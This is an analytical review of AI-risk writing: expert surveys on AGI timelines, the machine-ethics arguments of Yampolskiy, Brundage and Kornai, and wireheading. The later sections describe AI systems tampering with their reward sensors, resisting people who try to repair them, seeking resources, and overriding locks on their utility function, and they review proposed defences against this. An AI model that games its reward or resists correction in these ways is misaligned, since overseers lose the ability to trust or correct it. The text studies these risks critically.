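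Before asking for a year, they asked which kinds of research would contribute most, partly to make people think first. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience at 42% each. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. The systems that later made the most progress combined those last three. The groups differed most on whole brain emulation, which was chosen by 46% of the AGI participants and none of the most cited authors.

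About 18% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two people said there would never be even a 10% chance of success. Some respondents probably misread the option or left the dates blank.

### Superintelligence and its consequences

Müller and Bostrom next asked people to suppose that such a machine existed, and to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. They also asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. In the table, the first two columns of figures are medians and the others are means. The "good" column combines "extremely good" and "on balance good".

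| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 5% | 50% | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 75% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The poll's web page, which PT-AI hosts, gives overall figures for the outcomes (26%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 19%) that differ from the paper's (24%, 28%, 17%, 13% and 18%). The web page is almost certainly wrong. Its figures add up to 110%, although the form required each person's answers to total 100%. The paper's figures add up to 100% and are within about a point of the average of the four groups, weighted by the number of replies.

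The groups disagreed far more about what would follow the first such machine than about when it would arrive. The AGI participants thought superintelligence would very likely follow within 30 years, while the most cited authors gave it an even chance. The AGI participants, who were trying to build such machines, also gave the highest probability of an "existential catastrophe", three times the most cited authors' figure, and a high probability of an extremely good outcome. They seem to have expected the technology to be so powerful that its effects would be extreme, whether good or bad.

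The timing of the survey may also have influenced their answers. Müller and Bostrom sent the AGI group its questionnaire about ten days after a meeting with two afternoons on the risks of AGI. But the PT-AI group replied more than a year after its conference, which had only a few talks on superintelligence, and still gave catastrophe an 18% chance. The same organisers had invited both groups, so the effect of the talks is hard to separate from the effect of who came.

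### Who answered, and who refused

Dreyfus refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire but allowed them to quote his reasons. He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI, and that even writing the questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". If many people who thought as he did stayed away, the results would overstate experts' confidence in AI progress.

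To test this, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two cited authors expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their group's median, and the PT-AI participant expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry about bias but admitted that the sample was tiny. The other 25 still did not reply, so the check could not show what most of the non-respondents expected.

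An earlier poll, which the paper reprints, gives a stronger reason for doubt. In 2006, 123 participants at a Dartmouth anniversary conference were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never. The question was more demanding than the one in the Müller–Bostrom poll, but the gap between the results is too large to ignore. About two thirds of the replies to the Müller–Bostrom poll came from the two conferences, so its overall figures describe a rather unusual set of experts. The most cited authors are a better guide to the field, but only 29 of them replied.

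Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, arranged a rival poll in 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 of 193 fellows of the main American AI association (41%) said when they expected superintelligence. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that most experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat, because he considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon.

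The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who had himself answered "more than 25 years", objected strongly in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Bostrom had, and more than half of the cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Dafoe and Russell also argued that a distant danger can still deserve attention, as climate change does. Müller had made a similar point in his editorial, writing that he would get off a plane that had a 3% chance of crashing.

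Dafoe and Russell were right that the two polls largely agree. In the earlier poll, the most cited authors gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and an even chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Someone with those views would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 poll. The quarter of his respondents who answered "never" are harder to reconcile with the earlier poll, and suggest that it may indeed have included few outright sceptics. Dafoe and Russell also noted that Bostrom himself thought the earlier poll's medians gave too little weight to late dates. Etzioni replied that they agreed on the need for data, and apologised for having quoted an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump.

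### Larger surveys

A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reached far more people. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading venues. They used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which unaided machines must do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The 2047 date is slightly earlier than the one the most cited authors had given for an easier milestone ten years before.

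On the later questions, the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered more like the technical groups than the AGI participants. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 60% within 30 years. Their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 9%, close to the 8% from the most cited authors. The poll's overall figure of 18% was therefore probably too high for the field as a whole. Still, 38% of the 2023 researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, including some who were optimistic on balance.

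Grace and colleagues also found that small changes in wording greatly changed the dates people gave. When they asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be fully automatable, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. The format of the question mattered too. People who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 17 years ahead, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years ahead. Müller and Bostrom had used only the first format, so their dates are probably earlier than the same people would have given in the second. Such large effects suggest that many researchers have no settled forecast.

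### Forecasts and results in 2026

By 2026 many forecasters were predicting much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that volunteers in a forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. In late November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. These dates break the old pattern of placing AI about 25 years ahead. Critics of the 2012 poll worried about self-selection, which is a concern for these forecasts too, and Legg has a stake in the result.

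However, one forecaster behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, pushed their median date for AGI back from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. This was partly because the forecasters had corrected their model.

Forecasters can now check short-term predictions within months, which gives them some of the feedback that Armstrong and colleagues found missing. Experts' predictions have often been too cautious. In one survey, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although the set of problems changes over time.

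In another survey, in spring 2026, forecasters predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests), 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate may still be below 80%, but even 2028 looks like a late estimate.

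The researchers surveyed in 2023 seem to have been more wrong about mathematics. They gave most of 39 tasks an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, but expected solving a Millennium Prize problem to take much longer. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in three years. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters and the public, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

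Such results are harder to use for deciding who is right about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups agreed about the next benchmark scores but not about how far AI would still be from human level after reaching them.

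Nobody can yet score the 50% dates in the Müller–Bostrom poll. The 10% dates, from 2020 to 2024, passed without a machine that could do most human professions, but an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. AI still fell short of that definition in November 2026, when Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). If the machine arrives in the early 2030s, the AGI participants will have been closest, though their median will still have been several years too late. Many of them would also have been wrong about how it would be built, since nearly half expected copies of human brains to help.

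## Can ethics make a machine safe?

Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because its utility function values only winning games. An obvious remedy is to include right and wrong in the function as well. Three contributors to the conferences considered how well this could work. Roman Yampolskiy thought machine ethics was the wrong approach. Miles Brundage thought it could help but could never guarantee good behaviour. András Kornai thought a sufficiently rational machine would have to be moral whether or not anyone had taught it to be.

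The contributors meant different things by an ethical machine. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) distinguish machines whose behaviour is ethically acceptable from machines that can reason about ethics. A cash machine that doesn't steal card details behaves acceptably without any moral reasoning. A care robot may need moral reasoning to decide when a patient's health matters more than the patient's wish to be left alone. Machine ethics in the narrow sense tries to produce acceptable behaviour through moral reasoning. Yampolskiy wanted machines to behave acceptably without reasoning about ethics, while Kornai expected moral reasoning to be enough to produce acceptable behaviour.

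### Yampolskiy's case for engineering

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, the printed version of his Thessaloniki talk, Yampolskiy (2013) wrote that most papers on machine ethics did little more than repeat that machines need ethics and argue about whose. Candidates included Kantian, utilitarian and Jewish ethics. He thought nobody could settle the argument, because moral norms differ between people and no single code would satisfy all of humanity. He also doubted that human morality was a high enough standard. A machine might pass a "moral Turing test" by doing as well as a person on moral questions, but people sometimes behave immorally, and he did not want machines to do the same.

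He asked instead for machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", and quoted Robin Hanson in support. Hanson compared people living among far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to, who has few skills to offer and so cares mainly about whether its people will respect their property. He thought people could tolerate robots with all sorts of values, as long as the robots kept the peace with people under the same law the robots used among themselves.

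The argument depends mostly on that proviso. Robots might obey a law among themselves because each could retaliate against the others, but they would have no such reason to extend it to people who couldn't retaliate. Laws also use words like "reasonable" and "fair", so a law-abiding machine would still need some moral judgement. As for disagreement, Cave and colleagues point out that courts, votes and public consultations often produce a compromise that people accept even though they still disagree in principle. If such a compromise is good enough for Yampolskiy's law, it could be good enough for a machine's ethics too.

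Yampolskiy's main proposal was a new field, "AI safety engineering". Its one grand challenge was to design a safety mechanism that would still work in every later generation of a self-improving machine. A machine as good as a human engineer at designing its own successor might go through thousands of generations without human help. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to check. He himself reported the main doubt about this, that errors multiply as a system becomes more complex, and a single bug, or a short circuit that alters one component, could destroy the guarantee.

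The challenge resembles Omohundro's scaffolding strategy and shares its difficulty. Someone must define "safe" before a machine can prove that it is safe, and Yampolskiy did not do so in this paper. He soon restated the challenge as building systems with human-friendly values that they provably keep as they improve themselves. That is an improvement, but it brings back the question of which values to choose.

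Yampolskiy also argued that AGI research was unethical. He compared it to human cloning and proposed review boards that would restrict or ban projects that might lead to uncontrolled general intelligence, with an exception for work on safety. He reasoned that AGI could outcompete people at everything and so make them unnecessary, and that it might be conscious, in which case experiments could make it suffer. In the next section, however, he rejected rights for robots on the grounds that machines can't feel pain, or at least that people can design them not to. These claims are hard to reconcile. His argument against rights depends on builders knowing how to leave out the capacity to suffer, and if they know how, the risk of suffering is no longer a reason to restrict the research.

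He made this case to an audience of mostly philosophers. His paper for the Oxford conference, which was attended mostly by AGI researchers, was about how a machine might corrupt its own measure of success.

### Brundage on disagreement

Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, accepted that ethical programming could make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but denied that it could guarantee it. He attributed this to ethics itself, the limits of computers and the complexity of the world. He was then at Arizona State University and later led policy research at OpenAI.

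Programmers who want to give a machine the correct moral theory will have to choose one that most philosophers do not endorse. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, about 26% favoured deontology, which bases ethics on duties, 24% favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and 18% favoured virtue ethics. The remaining third gave some other answer.

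Each theory also gives answers in some cases that hardly anyone accepts. According to Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems that cause trouble for any attempt to write down formally what a machine should aim for. A puzzle by Derek Parfit shows the sort of conflict involved:

1. A world contains 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100.
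2. Another 1,000 people come into existence with a welfare of 10 each. Their lives are worth living and nobody else loses anything, so the change seems harmless.
3. Everyone then shares equally and ends up with 60. Total welfare rises from 110,000 to 120,000 and the inequality disappears, so this looks like an improvement.

Repeating the last two steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Few people would prefer that world to the first one, yet each step towards it seemed acceptable. A person can reject the argument without knowing where it went wrong, but a machine that maximises a fixed formula will pursue whatever outcome the formula scores highest. Eckersley concluded that an AGI should not have a utility function.

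*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) replies that any ethical theory has bugs, but so does any other set of instructions programmed into a machine. This is a good answer to anyone who would leave ethics out altogether. It doesn't answer Brundage, who only denied that ethics could provide a guarantee.

### Too many futures to check

A machine with the right ethical theory might still be unable to apply it. To judge an action by its results, the machine has to predict them. Brundage drew on Carson Reynolds's estimate that the computation this takes grows roughly as mⁿ, where m is the number of possible actions at each step, including other people's, and n is the number of steps predicted.

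A care robot might have to decide whether to wake a patient for a dose of medicine. In an example with invented figures, the robot, the patient and the patient's family have 20 possible actions between them at each step. Looking five steps ahead means checking 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of events, which is easy for a computer. Looking 20 steps ahead means checking about 10²⁶, which would take more than three billion years at a billion sequences a second. Reynolds thought duty-based ethics would need about as much computation.

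*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes Brundage's treatment of these limits as informal and earlier calculations like Reynolds's as "embryonic". It sorts moral problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A calculation like Reynolds's rules out only an exhaustive search. Chess programs play better than any human without checking every possible game, and people make moral decisions without checking every possible future. The limit shows that a machine will sometimes make moral mistakes, but not whether it will make more of them than a person would.

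More computing power would not supply missing facts. The care robot might reason perfectly and still harm the patient because nobody had told it about an allergy. A machine that follows rules can also err by allowing an exception it should have refused, or by refusing one it should have allowed. Making the machine more flexible reduces the second kind of error but tends to increase the first.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, thought that designers could ease the problem by building machines for one domain at a time, since a care robot needs to know about care and not much else. Six years after Brundage's paper, their survey found only 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build. For more than half of these, the designers reported only an informal evaluation or none. The field had no benchmarks and no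 agreement on the correct outputs. Only about one system in ten relied purely on learning, the method developers now use to build their most capable models.

### If machine ethics succeeded

Finally, Brundage argued that even "solving" machine ethics at a technical level would not be enough to ensure good results for society.

Ethics built into one machine does nothing to restrain another machine whose owner has left it out. Even honest and considerate machines could put millions of people out of work, and people could become dependent on them because they make good decisions. Yampolskiy had quoted a warning about this dependence from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a bomber. Kaczynski's scenario doesn't require a machine designed to seek power. He expected people to hand over one decision after another because machines got better results, until switching the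 machines off would amount to suicide.

A machine could also be sincerely moral by its own standards and still reach a terrible conclusion. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) imagined one that decides it would be best to kill everyone except a single "Noah" family and start again.

### Kornai's lower standard

Kornai, a researcher at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, tried to avoid these problems by asking only for a guarantee that a machine would not wipe people out. He did not need it to know the right thing to do in every situation, or to promote human values.

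Kornai called this the method of bounds, which gives up precision to gain reliability. For example, we can know that an AGI can't square the circle with ruler and compass without knowing its utility function, because mathematicians have proved that this is impossible for any machine, however intelligent. He hoped to bind machines to morality in the same way.

He thought only mathematics could provide enough certainty, and he supported this with a calculation. Physics limits a processor to roughly 10⁵⁶ operations a year. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 10⁸ years. If a machine is to be no more dangerous than nature, it can therefore make a fatal error at most once in

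10⁵⁶ × 10⁸ = 10⁶⁴ operations.

Kornai concluded that no physical lock could meet this standard, because physicists know even their best-measured constants to only about 12 digits. This doesn't follow, since the precision of a measurement is not a failure rate and engineers can combine safeguards. If two independent locks each fail once in a million times, both fail together only once in a trillion. The standard would also rule out Kornai's own remedy, because a machine that follows a proof still runs on hardware, and he acknowledged that a burst of gamma rays could always corrupt part of its memory. But his moral argument does not depend on this calculation.

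### Gewirth's argument

The moral argument comes from *Reason and Morality* (1978) by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. He addressed it to any "prospective purposive agent", meaning one that can act for a purpose and reason about what it does. Kornai thought every AGI would meet this description simply by being an AGI. Gewirth tried to show that such an agent must accept a moral principle or contradict itself, without assuming that it cares about morality.

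Kornai gives seven of the main steps, with their original numbers. The right-hand column applies them to Bostrom's machine, whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi.

| Step | What the agent must accept | The pi machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I do X voluntarily for some purpose E | It runs a program to get more digits |
| 2 | E is good, by my own definition of "good" | It counts more digits as good |
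| 3 | I need freedom and well-being in order to act at all | It can't calculate if people switch it off or take its hardware |
| 4 | My freedom and well-being are necessary goods | It must value these whatever else it values |
| **5 (most disputed)** | I have a right to my freedom and well-being | People ought not to switch it off or take its hardware |
| 9 | Other purposive agents have a right to theirs | It ought not to kill people or take what they need |
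| 13 | Every purposive agent has this right | The same rule applies to all |

Gewirth called the resulting rule the *principle of generic consistency*. It requires agents to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being along with their own, which makes it similar to the Golden Rule.

Kornai noted that Gewirth's freedom and well-being are among the drives Omohundro described and the instrumental goals Bostrom described. A machine could accept the first four steps and conclude that it should guard its power supply, by force if necessary. Gewirth's and Bostrom's views diverge at step 5.

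Gewirth justified step 5 by arguing that an agent can't regard something as indispensable and also accept that others may take it away. The agent must hold that they ought not to, which amounts to claiming a right. Step 9 then follows fairly easily, because the agent's only basis for claiming the right is that it is a purposive agent, so it has to grant the same right to every other purposive agent.

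Many critics think the argument fails at step 5. Bernard Williams objected that an agent can want its freedom, and resist anyone who threatens it, without thinking that person is doing anything wrong. Chess players, for example, need to keep their king safe to win, but they don't believe that their opponent ought not to attack it. The pi machine could likewise regard people as opponents to beat.

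Gewirth might answer that the "ought" in step 5 only expresses the agent's own interests, so that from the machine's point of view, people ought to leave it alone. But then the generalised claim is only that, from people's point of view, the machine ought to leave *them* alone. The machine can accept that and still interfere with them. The argument restrains the machine only if the "ought" in step 5 is stronger than the first four steps seem to justify.

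Kornai knew that many philosophers were unconvinced. Kai Nielsen had written that Gewirth's thesis "just has to be wrong", and that the task was to find where it went wrong. E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth turned wickedness into a kind of intellectual incompetence. Kornai replied that Bond might be right and that this was the point. If wickedness is a form of incompetence, more competent machines will avoid it and restrain the others.

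He argued that machines would be bound by morality only if someone formally shows Gewirth's argument to be conclusive, and he proposed this as a research programme without trying to settle the dispute himself. He expected the work to be hard because Gewirth's agent has unlimited time to think, whereas real agents often have to act before they have finished thinking. The logic must also handle intentions that last over time and sometimes fail. A loose coalition of machines might even reject step 1, because there would be no single "I" to act.

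### Checking the argument by computer

When Kornai was writing, the labour of formal proof was a serious obstacle. A team had recently finished a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result in algebra whose original proof filled 255 pages. The work took 15 people six years, many of them part-time, and the computer-checked version ran to about 170,000 lines. Gewirth's argument is longer than the original proof, at 380 pages of ordinary prose.

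Kornai thought that a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, could not yet be checked by computer. He imagined a bet in which people win $100 if the published proof is free of bugs and die if it isn't, and he expected few people to accept it.

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller had already checked a version of Gewirth's argument by computer in 2018, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof for the Principle of Generic Consistency in Isabelle/HOL*. Isabelle/HOL is a program that verifies every step of a proof. They encoded a logic of obligation in it and extended the logic to handle words such as "I", whose meaning depends on the speaker. The check confirmed that the principle follows from the premises they supplied. They mentioned that the argument might be used to limit the impact of AGI.

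This partly meets Kornai's condition, but it does less to settle the philosophical dispute. One premise links what an agent regards as necessarily good to an obligation to bring it about where possible, which is close to the move from step 4 to step 5 that critics reject. Someone who agrees with Williams can accept the computer's result but deny that premise.

Kornai's example of the power of formal reasoning illustrates the same difficulty. Thomas Aquinas held that even God can't create a mountain without creating a valley. Kornai defined a mountain as land higher than the surrounding land, so whoever makes a mountain also makes lower land, which Kornai counted as the valley. The logic is faultless, but a volcano that rises from a flat plain has lower land around it and no valley in the ordinary sense. The conclusion depends on the definition of "valley", and a proof about morality can depend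 in the same way on the definitions of "good", "ought" and "right".

Kornai continued the project with Michael Bukatin and Zsolt Zombori in *Safety without alignment* (2023). They proposed developing AI systems that include theorem provers inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and basing the systems' ethics on Gewirth's argument instead of on human values. They argued that an AGI's alignment with human values may fade as it evolves, but its rationality can only increase, because more rational systems would have an advantage over others. That is a good reason to tie ethics to rationality, if that can be done. But if "rational" only means good at reaching one's goals, a system could become more rational without becoming more moral.

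### Why Kornai denied the orthogonality thesis

In his 2014 editorial, Müller wrote only that Kornai thinks a sufficiently rational artificial agent would come to understand what is moral. When he reissued the papers as a book in 2016, Müller added that Kornai "thus denies" the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

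Kornai's argument would rule out one region of Bostrom's graph of intelligence against goals. A less intelligent agent could still have any goal, but an agent intelligent enough to understand Gewirth's argument would have to give up any goal that required violating other agents' rights. Bostrom had allowed for a few exceptions to his thesis, but this one would rule out the machines he was worried about.

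Kornai was more guarded than Müller's sentence suggests. He thought the thesis was "largely borne out by self-inspection", since people are free to choose their final goals. He claimed only that Gewirth's argument would "trump" the thesis for machines able to understand the argument, provided it turned out to have no errors.

The usual reply relies on Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation. A machine might accept every step of Gewirth's argument and still have no motivation to act on it. Kornai's comparison with mathematics doesn't rule this out. No machine can square the circle, whatever its goals, but a machine can hold contradictory beliefs or act against what it believes, as people do every day. Gewirth's argument, even if sound, therefore limits only what a machine can do *consistently*. If the pi machine's only goal is computing digits of pi, it has no reason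 to avoid a moral inconsistency that doesn't reduce how many digits it computes.

Kornai saw this problem. He described the pain of contradiction as "relatively mild" and quoted Robert Nozick's remark that someone willing to be called irrational "can skip away happily". He tried two answers.

One was about integrity. Kierkegaard and Sartre both thought that a person who refuses to be themselves falls into despair, so a mind at odds with itself suffers badly. But this is a claim about people, and a machine might not experience anything similar. Kornai also conceded that self-deception is common, and that nobody is likely to build an AGI that never has conflicting aims.

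Kornai's other answer was about competition. He hoped for a theorem showing that no system of logic can prove more than another without also proving Gewirth's conclusion. The most capable machines would then all have the proof, and they could restrain any that behaved like Attila the Hun. He called these remarks speculative. Even if someone found the theorem, it would show only that the most capable machines can derive the principle, not that they would obey it. Great ability doesn't guarantee ethical conduct in humans either, since the physicist Philipp Lenard won a Nobel Prize and was a fervent Nazi.

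*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* avoids the gap by building ethics into the definition of autonomy. A truly autonomous machine would not reprogram itself to escape ethics, because doing so would be unethical. The paper also discusses how engineers could install such scruples. This argument is easier to defend than Kornai's, but it gives less assurance of safety, because a machine without the scruples could be just as dangerous even though it would not count as autonomous.

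A machine that obeyed Gewirth's principle would still have to recognise people as agents. Most people have few qualms about poisoning termites, and Kornai noted that the easiest way to deny opponents their rights has always been to declare them subhuman. A superintelligence might likewise not count humans as agents. He suggested building the ability to recognise agents so deeply into machines that they could not easily remove it, or proving that a rational agent should, as a precaution, treat anything that looks and acts like an agent as one. He also thought people should treat one another better, because he saw no clear reason for a higher intelligence to look kindly on a species that lets its own members starve.

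### Training models in ethics

Brundage and Kornai wrote about machines that did not exist. By 2026 developers were routinely training language models to behave ethically, so Brundage's doubts can be compared with some results.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how the model itself behaved in fictional dilemmas. Its misbehaviour on this test fell to about zero, even though the training had been about other people's choices. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits.

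Disagreement among philosophers has turned out to be less of an obstacle than Brundage's paper suggests. Developers didn't have to pick the correct moral theory first, because a language model learns a great deal about ordinary morality from human writing, and they can then add to or correct what it learns. The disagreement remains, though, and people who object to parts of Claude's constitution, which a company wrote, have no vote on its contents.

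The limits of computation have also mattered less than the mⁿ formula implies. A language model gives advice by making a judgement, much as a person would, without working through every possible future. It can therefore be wrong in ways that nobody anticipated.

Brundage's central claim, that machine ethics cannot guarantee good behaviour, has held up well. A score near zero on one set of fictional dilemmas is encouraging, but it is only one test. In the attack on Hugging Face, moral doubts rarely stopped the agents that expressed them. The standard instructions and software that later reduced such attacks in tests are closer to Yampolskiy's engineering than to moral philosophy. Brundage's warning about success also applies, since anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it to ignore any ethics its developers taught it.

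The same attack is a problem for Kornai because it shows that a system can produce a moral objection and still act against it, as his critics would expect. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are slightly more favourable to him, because training that involved moral reasoning carried over to new situations better than training on the right behaviour alone. But that training may have changed the model's dispositions as well as its reasoning, so the results do not show that reasoning alone is enough. A proper test would present Gewirth's argument to a capable system with no moral training and see whether its behaviour changed. This would be hard to do with a language model, because the text it learns to reason from is full of human morality.

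## What keeps a machine from corrupting its own measure of success?

Even a machine with a good goal needs some measure of how well it is doing, and it might interfere with that measure. Suppose a chess machine receives a reward of 1 for each win and −1 for each loss. A moderately intelligent machine will try to win. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a more intelligent one could alter its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. In an invented example, a machine that wins 60% of its games and loses 40% averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per game. After altering its sensors, it receives 1 per game however badly it plays. If it maximises only the reward, it will therefore do better by tampering than by trying to win.

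Omohundro's chess robot had a utility function that counted games actually won, so it might rob a bank to play more chess. The machine with the altered sensors might give up chess altogether, but it could still be dangerous, because people might try to repair the sensors and it would have an instrumental reason to stop them.

### Rats, counterfeiters and Eurisko

Researchers call this kind of tampering *wireheading*, after experiments on rats by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s. Olds and Milner implanted an electrode in the part of each rat's brain that handles reward and let the rat stimulate it by pressing a lever. In his paper for the special issue, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy describes how the rats pressed the lever without rest and crossed an electrified grid to reach it. They lost interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died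 early.

Yampolskiy used "wireheading" for any way of getting a reward directly, without the useful work that normally earns it. His human examples include drug users, people who print counterfeit money, students who hack into school computers to change their grades, and companies that pay for good reviews. He also included contraception, reasoning that sexual pleasure evolved because it leads to reproduction. Most people who use contraception don't think they are cheating anybody, which shows that what counts as wireheading depends largely on whose purpose the reward is supposed to serve.

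He gave only two historical examples in machines, both from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Lenat often left it running overnight and found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules to value avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. In the other case, a rule searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it shared the credit for anything good that happened. Eurisko did not need to understand what it was doing in either case. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also leaves open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to tamper with its reward.

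Yampolskiy expected more capable machines to have many more ways of going wrong:

- **The reward signal.** A machine could imitate the press of its own reward button, or repeat one trivial rewarded action for ever. It could turn more and more matter into memory to store a larger score, and kill people who might lower it.
- **The reward function.** It could switch to an easier goal, or award itself a million points for an action that used to earn one.
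- **The senses.** It could build a virtual world in which its task is complete and live there.
- **The model of the world.** New knowledge can leave a reward function referring to things that no longer appear in the machine's picture of the world. A clever machine might bring this about deliberately.
- **People.** A machine rewarded for human happiness could alter people so that anything made them happy.

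Yampolskiy regarded much of this as the machine equivalent of addiction and mental illness, though he knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain. He also had to explain why some people take drugs if intelligent agents can see that wireheading defeats their goals. His answer was that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily. He thought someone with a cause they would never give up, such as Gandhi, is almost immune, while people who have achieved or lost their main goal are more vulnerable. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) tested the comparison on simple learning programs playing the video game Snake, and found conditions under which they became addicted to a "drug" that gave a sudden surge of reward. But the experimenters had put the drug in the game, so the result doesn't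 show that such a program would tamper with its own reward.

### The defences Yampolskiy reviewed

Yampolskiy went through the proposed remedies and found a gap in each.

| Defence | How it would work | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or hardwire the reward function | Lenat moved Eurisko's reward code to where the program could not edit it | A superintelligence could break the lock or get someone else to do it |
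| Reset the function | Any edit lasts only a short time | The machine can make one temporary edit after another |
| Revulsion | The machine has an aversion to editing its reward function | This fails in much the same ways as a lock |
| Indifference | Armstrong proposed adjusting the utility function so that the machine does not care whether its goals change | The machine can still act indirectly or through others |
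| Outside control | Laws, surveillance or other machines restrain it | Rules are unlikely to work well on machines, though a network of machines might control its members |
| Competition | Machines that wirehead fall behind the rest | A superintelligence may have no competitors |
| Learning the function | The machine works out from evidence which utility function to follow | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
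| Tying utility to the real world | Hibbard's approach, in which the goal is a state of the world | It is not obvious how to do this |

Many researchers thought that a sufficiently advanced machine would need none of these. If a chess machine values winning games, and its model of the world represents winning correctly, it can predict that increasing its own win counter will not win any games. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people to die.

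Yampolskiy replied that the example assumes Gandhi knows what the pill does. A real agent has to predict the effects of changing itself, and no agent can predict perfectly. An agent that was right 99% of the time would still get one in 100 decisions about modifying itself wrong. A superintelligence makes trillions of decisions a second, so he concluded that it would go wrong as soon as it was turned on.

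The conclusion is too strong. Very few of those decisions would involve self-modification, a cautious machine could refuse any change whose effects were unclear, and many mistakes would leave its goals intact. But a weaker version of the worry is still reasonable. If a machine makes 100 independent changes to itself, each with a 1% chance of a serious error, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. With 1,000 changes, the chance is about 0.004%. A machine that often rewrites itself would need an error rate far below 1% per change.

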